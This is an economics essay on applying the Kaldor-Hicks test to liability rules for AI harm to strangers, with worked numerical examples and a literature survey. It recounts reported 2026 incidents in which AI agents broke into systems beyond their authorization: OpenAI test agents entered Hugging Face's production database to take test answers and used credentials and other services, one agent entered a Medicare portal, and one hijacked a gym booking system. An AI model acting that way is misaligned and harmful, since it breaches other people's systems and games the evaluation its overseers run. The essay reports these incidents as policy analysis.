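# The Kaldor-Hicks Test and Liability for AI Harm to Third Parties

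## The compensation test, liability rules and harm to strangers

Economists use the Kaldor-Hicks test to judge whether a change in policy or law is an improvement. A change passes if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, even if they never pay anything. The test is named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, economists who each published a version of it in 1939. In the economic analysis of law, scholars have long applied it to liability, the rules that determine who pays when one party harms another. AI systems have begun to harm strangers, meaning people and organisations that never bought the systems, used them or agreed to their use. It is not obvious that the test can justify a liability rule that leaves a stranger unpaid, and two incidents in 2026 show why the question matters.

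### Two breaches in 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out a task through many steps of their own choosing) entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running the agents in an internal test of how well its models could find and exploit security holes. According to OpenAI (2026), the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took them from its live production database.

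The agents also reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services use, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, observed that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud systems was a dry run, a simulation that changes nothing (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

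The loss was mostly the cost of cleaning up. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, hired outside forensic specialists and kept its own staff working on the problem around the clock. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which was a small task for each user but one that a great many people had to consider. Hugging Face did not give a figure for any of these costs. Some of the cost fell elsewhere. OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services that its models had entered during the incident. The models used two of them to relay traffic and store data, and only read from the other two. Forlini reported that the agents launched the main attack from code that a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, was running.

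The gains went mostly to parties other than Hugging Face. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could attack computer systems, and it learned more than it had planned to. The company argued that this knowledge also helps defenders, which is plausible, and if so, anyone whose software becomes safer gains a little. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face some help in kind by contributing to its post-mortem and admitting it to a programme that gives security teams freer use of OpenAI's models, though nobody seems to have measured this help against the loss.

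*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted the complete record of what the agents had done, plus $100 million worth of computing power with which the Hugging Face community could build cyber defences. At that date OpenAI had agreed to neither. The $100 million does not track what Hugging Face lost, and the benefit would go to a wide community of developers, so it should not be read as a damages claim. Delangue was not suing, according to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (TechSpot, 2026), although a public interest law group later sued OpenAI, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

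Hugging Face was a stranger to the system that harmed it, but not to the developer. OpenAI publishes its open models, which anybody can download, through an official page on Hugging Face's site, and Hugging Face labels that account "Enterprise". *How to use OpenAI gpt-oss*, Hugging Face's guide to those models, describes the company's hosting service as the same infrastructure that runs OpenAI's public demonstration of them. Delangue, quoted in OpenAI's own statement, thanked OpenAI for collaborating "on this and other topics". None of these dealings appears to have covered the July test, though, and Hugging Face did not buy the agents, use them or agree to let them in. The relationship still makes some difference, because two firms that already do business could in principle have agreed beforehand who would bear a loss of this kind.

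The people affected by a second breach could not have made such an agreement. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Many Australians on Medicare presumably use ChatGPT, but that does not amount to consent to an OpenAI agent inside a health portal, and patients have no practical way to negotiate with an AI developer over the security of a government website. They are plainly strangers. The government could not have asked for payment before September because it did not know about the breach. Hugging Face also had to wait, though only five days passed between its public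 disclosure of the attack and OpenAI's admission, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Gainers, losers and the Corn Laws

A Pareto improvement, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Almost nothing a government does qualifies. Letting OpenAI run its test as it did was not a Pareto improvement, because it made Hugging Face worse off. It would not have been one even if the test had taught the world's defenders an enormous amount. If a society accepted only Pareto improvements, anyone who stood to lose from a change could block it.

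The Kaldor-Hicks test removes the veto. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor illustrated the test with the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846. These laws restricted grain imports, which kept grain prices and landowners' incomes high. Repeal hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread.

In an invented example, the landowners would together need £10 million to be exactly as well off as before repeal, and the bread buyers could together give up £15 million before losing all their gains. The buyers could pay the landowners in full and still be £5 million ahead, so repeal passes. If they actually pay the £10 million, repeal and payment together make a Pareto improvement. If they keep the money, the landowners are £10 million worse off, but repeal still passes because the test requires only hypothetical compensation,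 which the gainers could pay but need not.

Economists wanted a test like this because they had no way to measure happiness. Nineteenth-century utilitarians thought happiness, or utility, could be measured much as weight is. On that view, one could judge the repeal of the Corn Laws by adding up the extra happiness of the bread buyers, subtracting the landowners' lost happiness and checking whether the result was positive. Most twentieth-century economists gave this up because nobody had worked out how to do the measuring. There is no known way to check that one situation is five times as good for Eve as another, and no agreed scale on which to add Eve's happiness to Adam's.

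Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, compared the problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that work on different principles and whose readings need not agree. An economist could ignore the thermometers and substitute a personal view of what is good for society, but Hicks thought that was work for prophets and social reformers. Or the economist could average the readings, but an average needs weights, and Hicks saw no reason to choose one set over another, including equal weights for everybody. He added that Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou, the leading economists who had worked this way, ignored the fact that a pound may matter more to a poor person than to a rich one.

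Some of Hicks's colleagues had concluded that economists should stop recommending policies altogether, since a liberal and a socialist would always recommend different ones. Hicks called this conclusion "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept". Kaldor's test offered an alternative because it relies on each person's own valuation of their gain or loss. The £10 million is the amount that the landowner thinks would make up for the loss, and the buyers' £15 million is likewise based on their own valuation, so the economist doesn't have to judge whether a landowner's loss matters more than a labourer's extra food. The test compares these gains and losses in money, which has the drawback that a pound counts the same whoever holds it. Tibor Scitovsky also found in 1941 that in some cases a change and its reversal both pass the test.

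Kaldor took no position on whether the landowners should get their £10 million. He held that an economist had made the case for repeal by showing that the gains were large enough to compensate them, and that whether to pay was "a political question". This follows fairly directly from the purpose of the test, which was to avoid judging how much the same sum is worth to different people. Anyone who says that the landowners deserve the money, or that the bread buyers should keep it, is making that judgement.

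Kaldor's separation of efficiency from compensation works well enough for a tariff, because Parliament can repeal the Corn Laws and vote later on whether to compensate landowners. It works less well for liability, since a liability rule is already a decision about payment. A legislature that chooses such a rule has answered Kaldor's political question of whether to compensate the losers, at least until it sets up some other way of paying the victims.

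Hicks reached much the same test by a slightly different route, and he worried more about the losers. He began with what he called a "permitted reorganisation" of the economy, one that leaves nobody worse off. He then noticed that no simple reform in a market economy meets this condition, because any ordinary policy change moves prices, and every price change hurts either buyers or sellers. He therefore widened the term to cover any reorganisation that would allow the gainers to compensate the losers and still be better off.

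Hicks acknowledged that reformers had usually pushed their measures through amid clashing interests without paying the losers, so that economic progress had built up "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He still did not conclude that losers should always get compensation. An economist might think that the losers in some case deserve little sympathy, or that they should have allowed for the risk of loss. Hicks granted that the second reason was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as new inventions, but he thought that reformers who always relied on it would weaken the case for efficiency in general.

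That reason may not fit strangers well. A weaver can perhaps foresee that somebody will invent a better loom. Hugging Face knew that people attack computer systems and had defences in place, so it had allowed for at least some of the risk. A Medicare patient could not have done anything similar. Hicks also knew that his analysis was weakest where people's activities affect others without any payment between them. Harm to strangers belongs to this category, which Hicks wrote concealed "some of the gravest philosophical issues about the relationship between the individual and society" before he moved on to other topics.

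Hicks advised economists to consider every reform together with compensation that would make it roughly harmless to the losers. He also wanted them to count the costs of compensation, since a tax that raises the money may discourage useful work. He expected that some reforms with small gains would then not be worth making. This approach is much more demanding than the bare test. An economist who followed it strictly would not recommend a liability rule for AI developers without also saying how, or whether, the strangers would be paid.

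### Four rules for who pays

Liability is one of the main ways hypothetical compensation becomes actual. When a court orders the injurer (the party that caused the harm) to pay the victim, a gainer pays money that it otherwise merely could have paid. The July case suits a comparison of four liability rules because OpenAI was both the developer, the firm that builds a model, and the deployer, the firm or person that puts it to use.

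- No liability: the injurer owes nothing for the harm it causes, however careless it was. Hugging Face would pay for its own clean-up, and OpenAI would keep whatever it learned from the test.
- Negligence: the injurer is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. OpenAI would pay if a reasonably careful developer would have stopped the agents, and otherwise Hugging Face would bear the loss just as it would under no liability.
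- Strict liability: the injurer is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. OpenAI would pay for the clean-up even if it had taken every sensible precaution.
- Liability shield: a law frees a developer from some liability, usually on conditions. If a legislature had shielded every developer that publishes a safety plan, for example, and OpenAI had published one, Hugging Face could not recover the losses that the shield covered, even if the test itself was careless.

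Negligence, unlike strict liability, depends on whether OpenAI was careful, and the public evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI wrote that it had deliberately left off the safeguards it applies to released models, because the test was meant to measure everything the models could do. A court might or might not accept that reason. According to TechSpot, some security researchers blamed human error in the way OpenAI had set up the test. Afterwards OpenAI introduced stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". So OpenAI could have taken more care, but its research would have been slower, and a court needs some way to tell whether the extra care would have justified the delay.

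### The Hand formula

The best-known answer comes from Learned Hand, a United States federal appeals judge. In 1947 Hand decided *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was away. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how serious the damage would be if it did, and how much of a burden it was to keep someone there. In symbols, a precaution is required if

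B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm that it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. P × L is the expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. An injurer who skips a precaution that meets this condition is negligent. One who skips a precaution that costs more than the expected harm it prevents is not.

In a made-up example, a test like OpenAI's has a 5 per cent chance, without any special care, of ending in a break-in that costs an outside company $10 million. Staff who watch the agents around the clock would cost $200,000 and cut the chance to 1 per cent. That prevents expected harm of 4 per cent of $10 million, or $400,000, so the formula requires it. A further measure, such as a wholly separate computer network, would cost another $300,000 and remove the last 1 per cent. It prevents only $100,000 of expected harm, so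 the formula does not require it. That $100,000 is the residual harm, which remains after every precaution worth its cost has been taken.

Each of these steps is a small Kaldor-Hicks test. Take the round-the-clock staff. A duty to employ them costs the developer $200,000 and spares possible victims $400,000, so the victims could cover the developer's whole cost and still be $200,000 better off. The duty passes. Now take the separate network. If the law lets the developer go without it, the developer saves $300,000 and the possible victims carry an extra $100,000 of expected harm. The developer could pay them the $100,000 and keep $200,000, so permission to go without passes as well. (This assumes that a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million is worth exactly $100,000 to the person who faces it, and plenty of people would want more than that to accept such a risk.)

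Under negligence, nobody makes that $100,000 payment. The developer owes damages if it skimps on the staff, because they are required under the formula. If it hires the staff but goes without the network, and an agent still breaks into a stranger's systems, a court would not call the developer careless. It owes nothing, and the stranger bears the loss. The extra precaution is not required under the formula precisely because the gainers could pay for the residual harm.

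The comparison of savings and losses also depends on when one makes it. Ex ante, before anyone knows who will be harmed, omitting separate networks saves more than it is expected to cost. Over a hundred such tests the developers save $30 million and should expect about one break-in, costing $10 million. Ex post, after the break-in, one company has lost $10 million, and the developer whose agents caused the loss saved only $300,000 on that test. The compensation that the Kaldor-Hicks test relies on would have to come out of the savings from all hundred tests, most of which harmed nobody.

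Strict liability would make the developer pay the company. Under negligence or no liability, the company gets nothing and the developers keep their savings. Any of these rules is compatible with a finding that the gains were large enough to cover the losses. This leaves open whether a rule is justified when the gainers could pay the strangers but do not.

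## How the test ranks liability rules when the victims are strangers

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a core dispute over AI agents is whether companies should face strict liability or only negligence. In one of the article's examples, from Australia, a fitness class was already full when a user told an AI agent to find a place in it. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and gave the user a place that belonged to somebody else. To apply the Kaldor-Hicks test to this dispute, an economist has to estimate how each rule affects the users who gain from such agents, strangers like the person who lost the place, and anyone else.

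### One service under four rules

In an invented example, competing developers sell an AI agent that runs errands online. Each errand costs the developer $10 and causes strangers $6 of expected harm, because one errand in a thousand does $6,000 of damage. Spending another $2 per errand to check the agent's actions halves the expected harm to $3, and no further precaution is worth its cost. Users value 600,000 errands at $20 each and another 400,000 at $13 each. Competition keeps the price equal to the developer's cost, including any damages the developer expects to pay, so developers earn no profit and users get all the gains from the service.

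Under no liability, the developer has no reason to spend the $2. The price is $10 and users buy all one million errands. They gain $10 on each of the first 600,000 and $3 on each of the rest, or $7.2 million in total. Strangers lose $6 million, leaving a net gain of $1.2 million.

Under negligence, reasonable care includes the $2 check, because it prevents $3 of harm. A developer that skipped it would owe an average of $6 in damages per errand, so it pays for the check and owes nothing. The price rises to $12. Users still buy every errand and gain $5.2 million, while strangers lose $3 million, for a net gain of $2.2 million.

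Under strict liability, the developer pays for all the harm. It still buys the check, since $12 plus $3 in damages is cheaper than $10 plus $6. The price is now $15, so users give up the 400,000 errands that are worth only $13 to them. They gain $5 on each of the other 600,000, or $3 million in total. Strangers receive damages equal to the $1.8 million of harm they suffer.

The fourth rule is a form of decoupled liability, in which the injurer pays a different amount from what the victim receives. The developer pays the same damages as under strict liability, but the state keeps them.

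| Rule | Price | Errands | Users' gain | Strangers' unpaid loss | State's receipts | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $10 | 1,000,000 | $7.2m | $6m | 0 | $1.2m |
| Negligence | $12 | 1,000,000 | $5.2m | $3m | 0 | $2.2m |
| Strict liability | $15 | 600,000 | $3m | 0 | 0 | $3m |
| Strict liability, damages to the state | $15 | 600,000 | $3m | $1.8m | $1.8m | $3m |

The test ranks the rules by their net gain. Switching from negligence to strict liability saves strangers $3 million and costs users $2.2 million. The switch passes because the strangers could compensate the users and keep $0.8 million. Even no liability passes if the only alternative is to ban the service, because the users' $7.2 million gain would cover the strangers' $6 million loss.

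Strict liability beats negligence by $0.8 million entirely because users give up 400,000 errands. Each errand was worth $13 to the user but cost $15 including the harm, a waste of $2. The payment to strangers doesn't contribute to the difference, because users pay every dollar of it through the price. If the example had left out these errands, the two rules would tie at $3 million, although strangers would bear $1.8 million of harm under negligence and none under strict liability.

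The last two rows of the table tie. When the state keeps the damages, strangers are $1.8 million worse off and the state is $1.8 million better off, so the test gives an economist no reason to prefer either rule. On Kaldor's view, the choice between them would be a political question.

### Care and activity level

Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) makes the distinction behind these results, between care, which is how carefully someone does something, and activity level, which is how much of it they do. In one of his examples, a taxi driver who takes due care still hits a pedestrian now and then, and under negligence owes nothing for it. Fares therefore leave out the cost of the pedestrians' injuries, so passengers take too many rides and taxis cause too many accidents. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected cost of the injuries and people take fewer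 taxis.

In Shavell's model of sellers and strangers, x is the seller's care and y is the quantity sold. Buyers get total benefits b(y), each unit costs c(x) to produce, and each unit causes expected harm l(x). Social welfare is

W = b(y) − y × c(x) − y × l(x)

For strict liability in the errand example, this is $12 million of benefits minus $7.2 million of costs and $1.8 million of harm, which gives the $3 million in the table. Damages do not appear in the formula because they cancel out. If developers pay strangers D and recover it through the price, users end up with b(y) − y × c(x) − D and strangers with D − y × l(x), so D disappears from the sum. Shavell stated at the outset that he was leaving distributional equity aside. He also assumed that everyone is indifferent to risk and that the legal system costs nothing to run. Under those assumptions, and when strangers cannot affect the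 risk, he showed that strict liability is efficient, negligence is worse and no liability is worse still.

A court could in principle fix the weakness of negligence by treating too much activity as careless. Shavell doubted that courts could do this well, since they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. A judge can ask whether a developer should have checked what its agent was doing, but it is much harder to see how a judge would decide that 600,000 errands are fine and a million are too many. Shavell noted that the same problem affects anything else the standard of care leaves out, such as a firm's research into safety technology. This probably matters a good deal for AI, because courts would struggle to say how much safety research a careful developer does.

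Under negligence, requiring too much care can increase the net gain. Suppose a court required a further precaution that cost $1.10 per errand and made no errand safer. The price would rise to $13.10, and users would give up the 400,000 errands worth $13. Their gain would fall to $4.14 million and the strangers' loss to $1.8 million, so the net gain would be $2.34 million, compared with $2.2 million without the extra precaution. Shavell showed that under fairly weak assumptions, the best standard of care for a negligence rule is stricter than the care that would be efficient in itself. Even with that stricter standard, negligence does worse than strict liability.

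The argument also bears on which activities should carry strict liability. Courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) objects to the second condition. His 1980 argument suggests one reason to object, which is that the total harm from excessive activity, if anything, grows as an activity becomes common. It would soon be hard to call AI agents uncommon, so a court that kept the condition might apply negligence to them just as the number of errands they ran rose sharply.

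Strangers can sometimes reduce the harm too. Hugging Face, for instance, decides how to defend its own databases. Shavell found that when both sides' activity affects the risk, no liability rule gives both the right incentives, because each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible. The choice of rule then depends on whose activity is more important to control. He pointed out that the law already tends to impose strict liability where the injurer does something distinctive, such as keeping wild animals, and the victims are just going about their lives. A patient whose records sit in a Medicare portal fits that description well, but a company that hosts other people's software fits it less well. For victims like the company, Shavell considered strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence, under which a careless victim recovers nothing.

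### When outsiders gain from the service

So far, only users gain from an errand. Suppose each errand also gives the wider public a $3 benefit, perhaps because developers learn from it and publish what they learn. Negligence produces a million errands, so the public gains $3 million and the net gain rises from $2.2 million to $5.2 million. Strict liability produces only 600,000 errands, so the public gains $1.8 million and the net gain is $4.8 million. The test now ranks negligence above strict liability, even though negligence still leaves strangers with $3 million in uncompensated losses.

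The ranking changes because an errand worth $13 to its user also brings the public $3 in benefits, so its total value of $16 exceeds its $15 cost. Any public benefit above $2 per errand is enough to reverse the order. A developer arguing for a lighter rule therefore has a strong reason to stress benefits to people other than its customers, which are the hardest part of the calculation to check. Much of the argument over AI liability may depend on whether these benefits are large enough to reverse the ranking.

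Even if the $3 public benefit per errand is real, it does not by itself justify leaving strangers uncompensated. The public could keep strict liability to address the harm and pay developers a subsidy of $3 per errand to address the shortage of errands. The price would fall from $15 to $12, users would buy all one million errands and gain $5.2 million, and strangers would be fully compensated for their $3 million of harm. The public would break even, receiving $3 million in benefits and paying $3 million in subsidies. The net gain would be $5.2 million, the same as under negligence.

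This equality assumes that the state can raise the $3 million at no cost. Hicks wanted economists to count the costs of raising money for compensation. If the tax does even $100,000 of damage to the economy, the net gain falls to $5.1 million and the test favours negligence, under which strangers bear $3 million of harm. But negligence has its own costs, because courts have to find out how careful each developer was, so it is not obvious which rule the test would favour in practice.

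### What buyers have that strangers lack

Every rule produces the same $3 million gain if the errands harm the users themselves, rather than strangers, and the users know the risk. Users deduct the expected harm from what they are willing to pay. Under no liability, a careless developer offers an errand at $10 with $6 of expected harm, for a full price of $16. A careful one charges $12 with $3 of expected harm, for a full price of $15, and wins all the business. Users buy the 600,000 errands worth $20 to them, skip the ones worth $13, and gain $3 million. Under negligence, the full price is also $15. Under strict liability, users pay $15 and are compensated for any losses.

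Shavell reached this result for customers who know the risk of each seller's product, and he also considered customers who know less. If errand users know only the average risk, they cannot tell which developers are careful, so no developer can charge more for being careful. All developers then skip the check, the full price is $16, and the net gain under no liability drops to $2.4 million. The net gain under negligence and strict liability is still $3 million.

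If users ignore the risk completely, they buy all one million errands under either no liability or negligence, and the net gain is $1.2 million under no liability and $2.2 million under negligence. These figures match those in the table for strangers, because a buyer who is unaware of a risk to themselves behaves the same way as one who knows about a risk to someone else and does not care.

This is why liability matters more for strangers than for informed customers. The user who wanted a place in the fitness class had no financial reason to pay extra for an agent that would leave other people's bookings alone, and the person who lost the place was not the developer's customer. Li, Faure and Havu (2022) add in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* that some victims of AI have no contract with anyone in the supply chain, so they cannot bargain over the risk.

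Buyers may still pay something for the safety of strangers. Some users do care what their agents do to others, and a business that deploys an agent may worry about its reputation. But Parisi (2023), in *Liability or No Liability?*, doubts that buyers will pay for such safety when they can avoid liability by using the product carefully, since a safer product would then reduce accidents but not the buyer's expected bill. Parisi's remedy is to make the manufacturer bear the losses that remain when both the operator and the victim were careful. Safer products would then be cheaper because their makers would expect to pay less in damages, and buyers would choose them without knowing or caring about safety. The $15 price has this effect in the errand example.

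### Damages paid to the state

Some economists have proposed making injurers pay more in damages than victims receive. *Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) analyses how this could reduce spending on lawsuits. If victims receive less, fewer of them sue. If injurers pay more in each case that does go ahead, they have as much reason to be careful as before. Suppose that halving the awards halves the number of lawsuits. Doubling what the injurer pays in each one leaves its total bill unchanged, and society spends less on lawyers. The Kaldor-Hicks test counts that saving as a gain, so when lawsuits are expensive, an economist relying on the test may favour a rule that pays strangers less than they lost.

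Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, gave a different reason for having damages paid to the state. In his model two self-driving cars collide and each owner loses $25,000, so the accident costs society $50,000. Under ordinary strict liability each owner pays the other $25,000. Each is still out $25,000, as if there were no liability, and so has too little reason to buy a safe car or to drive less. If both pay the state instead, each bears their own $25,000 loss plus $25,000 in damages, which is the full cost of the accident, and so has the right incentives. Shavell got the same result when manufacturers paid and recovered the money from owners through a fee per mile. He thought owners could insure themselves against the losses that nobody would reimburse.

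The argument depends on each party being both an injurer and a victim. When AI harms strangers, the developer usually suffers little of the damage itself, so ordinary strict liability already makes it face the full cost. Shavell accepted that his rule might bring only modest gains where injurers and victims are distinct. He also saw a serious drawback in the parties' incentive to hide accidents, since the two owners would jointly save $50,000 by keeping quiet. Self-driving cars record their own collisions, which makes concealment difficult, but concealment may be easier when AI agents enter other people's systems. The Australian government took about three months to learn of the Medicare breach. A stranger who expects no money has little reason to look for a breach or report one, and a developer that would have to pay the state has a strong incentive not to disclose it.

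Shavell's 1980 article also mentions that combining negligence with a tax on the activity can give a similar result. A tax of $3 per errand, added to the $12 price under negligence, would reduce errands to 600,000. The net gain would be $3 million, the state would collect $1.8 million, and strangers would bear $1.8 million of harm. These amounts are the same as under strict liability with damages paid to the state. At least three arrangements therefore reach the highest net gain in the example, but only one of them pays the strangers.

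### What formal models of AI liability add

Several economists have recently built models of AI liability that relax the assumptions in the errand example. Like Shavell, they mostly leave out distribution. Li and colleagues say they do not discuss it, and a 2025 version of *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, describes the people harmed as "(unmodeled) third parties". The models are mainly useful for showing how a rule changes the behaviour of developers and deployers.

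De Chiara and colleagues separate the developer from the deployer, which the errand example does not do. In their 2026 version, the deployer is an expert such as a doctor, lawyer or architect. The expert chooses between a safe course and a risky one that may harm someone else, and can consult an AI system whose advice is sometimes baseless. Checking the advice costs money and does not always reveal the error. The developer can invest in making the system more accurate, but the expert cannot observe the size of that investment.

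If the expert is liable, they have the right incentives to check the advice and to decide whether to go ahead. But the developer then has no reason to invest in accuracy, because buyers cannot tell how accurate a system is. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert has less reason to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that expert liability is better only when checking the advice is vital. As the technology improves and checking matters less, the balance shifts towards developer liability. They also find that developer liability can make experts use AI too little, because an expert who knows they will not bother to check may fear for their reputation and avoid the system.

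The answer depends heavily on what buyers can see. According to De Chiara and colleagues, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier (2005) found that making only users liable is efficient when users can afford to pay damages and can observe how safe the product is. In the errand example, users would pay $12 for the service and expect to pay another $3 in damages, which leads to the same 600,000 errands. Strangers receive compensation in either case, provided that whoever is liable can pay.

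The ranking of liability rules also depends on assumptions about competition. In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li study a monopoly that invests in making robots more autonomous, where the robots may harm third parties in either autonomous or human-driven mode. In their model, the ranking depends on the size of the market, and extensive strict liability never dominates the alternatives.

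The errand example suggests why a monopoly might weaken the usual case for strict liability. A single developer that had to choose one price would charge $20 and sell only 600,000 errands under any of the rules, because it would earn less by cutting the price to $13. That price of $20 already eliminates the wasteful errands. Negligence and strict liability then both give a net gain of $3 million, and differ only in whether the strangers or the developer bear the $1.8 million of harm. Langlais and Li's model is more complex, but the example shows that strict liability's advantage in the table depends on developers passing their costs on to users who respond by buying less.

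Liability can also affect whether a developer tries to find out about harm. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that can divert some of its resources to investigating its product's risks, which lowers the chance that the product succeeds. A regulator can act only once the product is on the market, and can impose a fine only if somebody has proved the harm. In the model, rules that lead the regulator to decide efficiently also leave the firm with no reason to investigate. If expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows the product when nobody knows the harm, so discovering it only exposes the firm to a fine. If expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless somebody proves the harm, in which case it imposes a fine that takes all the profit.

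The fines in this model move money from the firm to consumers, so, like damages, they cancel out in the total. Unlike these fines, strict liability makes a developer pay when harm occurs whether or not it looked for the danger beforehand, so it does not save money by staying ignorant. Figueroa and colleagues cite a 1992 paper by Shavell that found that strict liability gives firms a reason to learn about risks.

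In models of medical AI, the best liability rule also depends on the circumstances. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, sets out when the best rule would be no liability, strict liability, negligence or a safe harbour, and warns that developers can design the record that a later finding of liability will depend on. Mao, Huang and Shen (2026), in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, find that as the AI becomes more accurate, the best level of liability may fall steadily or rise before falling, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is. The patients in these models are not quite strangers, since they chose to see a doctor, though they may have had no say over the software.

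In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) directly challenge the idea that a developer should pay exactly what the victims lost. They consider partly autonomous products, such as some cars, that can harm third parties in ordinary accidents and may also cause a disaster so large that nobody could make the developer pay for all of it. They find that it can be worth setting liability for the ordinary accidents above the actual harm. This discourages developers from making products too autonomous, and it can increase welfare even when developers do less research as a result.

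Suppose developers in the errand example can also sell a more autonomous agent. It costs $1.50 less per errand but causes $4 of ordinary harm instead of $3, plus $2 of expected harm from a possible disaster for which the developer would never pay. Under strict liability for ordinary harm, the autonomous agent costs the developer $14.50 per errand and the standard one costs $15, so developers choose the autonomous agent. Users buy 600,000 errands and gain $3.3 million, while strangers bear $1.2 million in expected harm from the disaster, for a net gain of $2.1 million.

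If a court doubles the damages, the autonomous agent costs $18.50 and the standard one $18, so developers switch to the standard agent. Users gain only $1.2 million, while strangers receive $3.6 million for $1.8 million of harm, and the net gain is back to $3 million. The extra damages work because the autonomous agent also causes more ordinary accidents, so they raise its cost by more. If it caused no more of them than the standard agent, doubling the damages would not change which agent developers chose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes a related remedy, punitive damages when an AI system does harm that could easily have turned into an uninsurable catastrophe.

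In Chen and Hua's model, a well-designed liability rule can be fully efficient when a developer's research reduces the product's risks in general. But no liability rule is fully efficient when the research aims specifically at reducing the risk of a disaster. In the version published in The Economic Journal, they add that regulation limiting the extreme risk directly can do better for that kind of research.

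## First position: choose the efficient rule and leave fairness to taxes and insurance

Many economists would accept the ranking in the errand example and choose the rule with the highest net gain, even if it left strangers to bear their own losses. They usually agree that it matters who ends up with what, but they argue that liability law is a poor tool for deciding this and that taxes and insurance can do it at lower cost.

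### Accidents, precautions and lawsuits

On this view, liability law should minimize the total cost of accidents. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) includes in that total the cost of precautions, the harm that still occurs and the cost of lawsuits. The errand example left out the cost of lawsuits. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on legal fees, courts and litigants' time for every dollar a victim receives.

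Costs on that scale can change the ranking. In the errand example, strict liability paid strangers $1.8 million and produced a net gain of $3 million, $0.8 million more than negligence. If each dollar paid to strangers costs another dollar to deliver, the net gain under strict liability falls to $1.2 million. The gain under negligence stays at $2.2 million, as long as every developer takes the required care and strangers, knowing this, never sue. Negligence then ranks higher under the Kaldor-Hicks test, and strangers bear $3 million of harm. Legal costs of 45 cents per dollar paid would be enough to reverse the order.

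In practice some strangers would sue under negligence too, because they often can't tell how careful a developer was. Shavell expects fewer lawsuits under negligence but more expensive ones, since someone has to establish whether the injurer took care. He sees no general reason to think either rule is cheaper to run. If lawsuits under negligence cost more than $1 million, strict liability is again the more efficient rule.

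The same reasoning sometimes supports more lawsuits. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident that costs the victim $100 is certain to happen unless the injurer spends $1 on care, which reduces the chance to 1 in 100. Suing costs $200, so no victim sues, no injurer takes care, and each case costs society $100. If victims did sue, injurers would take care and the average cost would fall to $4, including the occasional lawsuit. The users who had to replace their access tokens after the Hugging Face breach were in roughly this position, because each user's loss was too small to sue over. An economist with this view might subsidise such lawsuits, but would also bar lawsuits that make nobody more careful, even if the victims badly need the money.

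### Why taxes redistribute at lower cost

A society might reasonably accept a smaller total in return for a fairer division of it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School gave the standard argument against using legal rules to make the division fairer. *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?* (Kaplow and Shavell 2000) gives a later example, in which rich people's yachts collide with poor fishermen's small boats. Damages equal to the harm give yacht owners the right incentive to be careful. Higher damages would make them a little too careful but would also move money to the fishermen. Since income taxes discourage work, letting the courts do some of the redistributing seems sensible.

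Kaplow and Shavell (1994) had already found the flaw in this idea in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose high earners pay 30 per cent income tax, and courts set damages that rise with the injurer's income, costing them another 1 per cent of their income. A high earner then keeps $690 of an extra $1,000. If courts go back to ordinary damages and the tax rises to 31 per cent, the high earner still keeps $690, so the reward for working is the same.

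The legal rule and the tax both distort how much the lawyer works, but the legal rule also distorts how carefully the lawyer sails. Suppose a collision does $10,000 of damage, and a $150 radar would make one less likely by 1 percentage point. The radar prevents $100 of expected harm, so it isn't worth buying. If the court doubles the damages, the lawyer buys it to save $200 in expected damages, and society wastes $50 that it would not waste under the tax.

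Kaplow and Shavell worked through a fuller example in which everyone bears $1,000 of accident costs under the efficient rule, counting precautions, harm and damages paid, less damages received. A rule that favours the poor lowers the cost to $500 for people with no income and raises it to $2,000 for people who earn $100,000. The example also includes a 20 per cent income tax that pays money to people with low incomes. The table compares the rule that favours the poor under this tax with the efficient rule under an adjusted tax.

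| | No income | Income of $100,000 |
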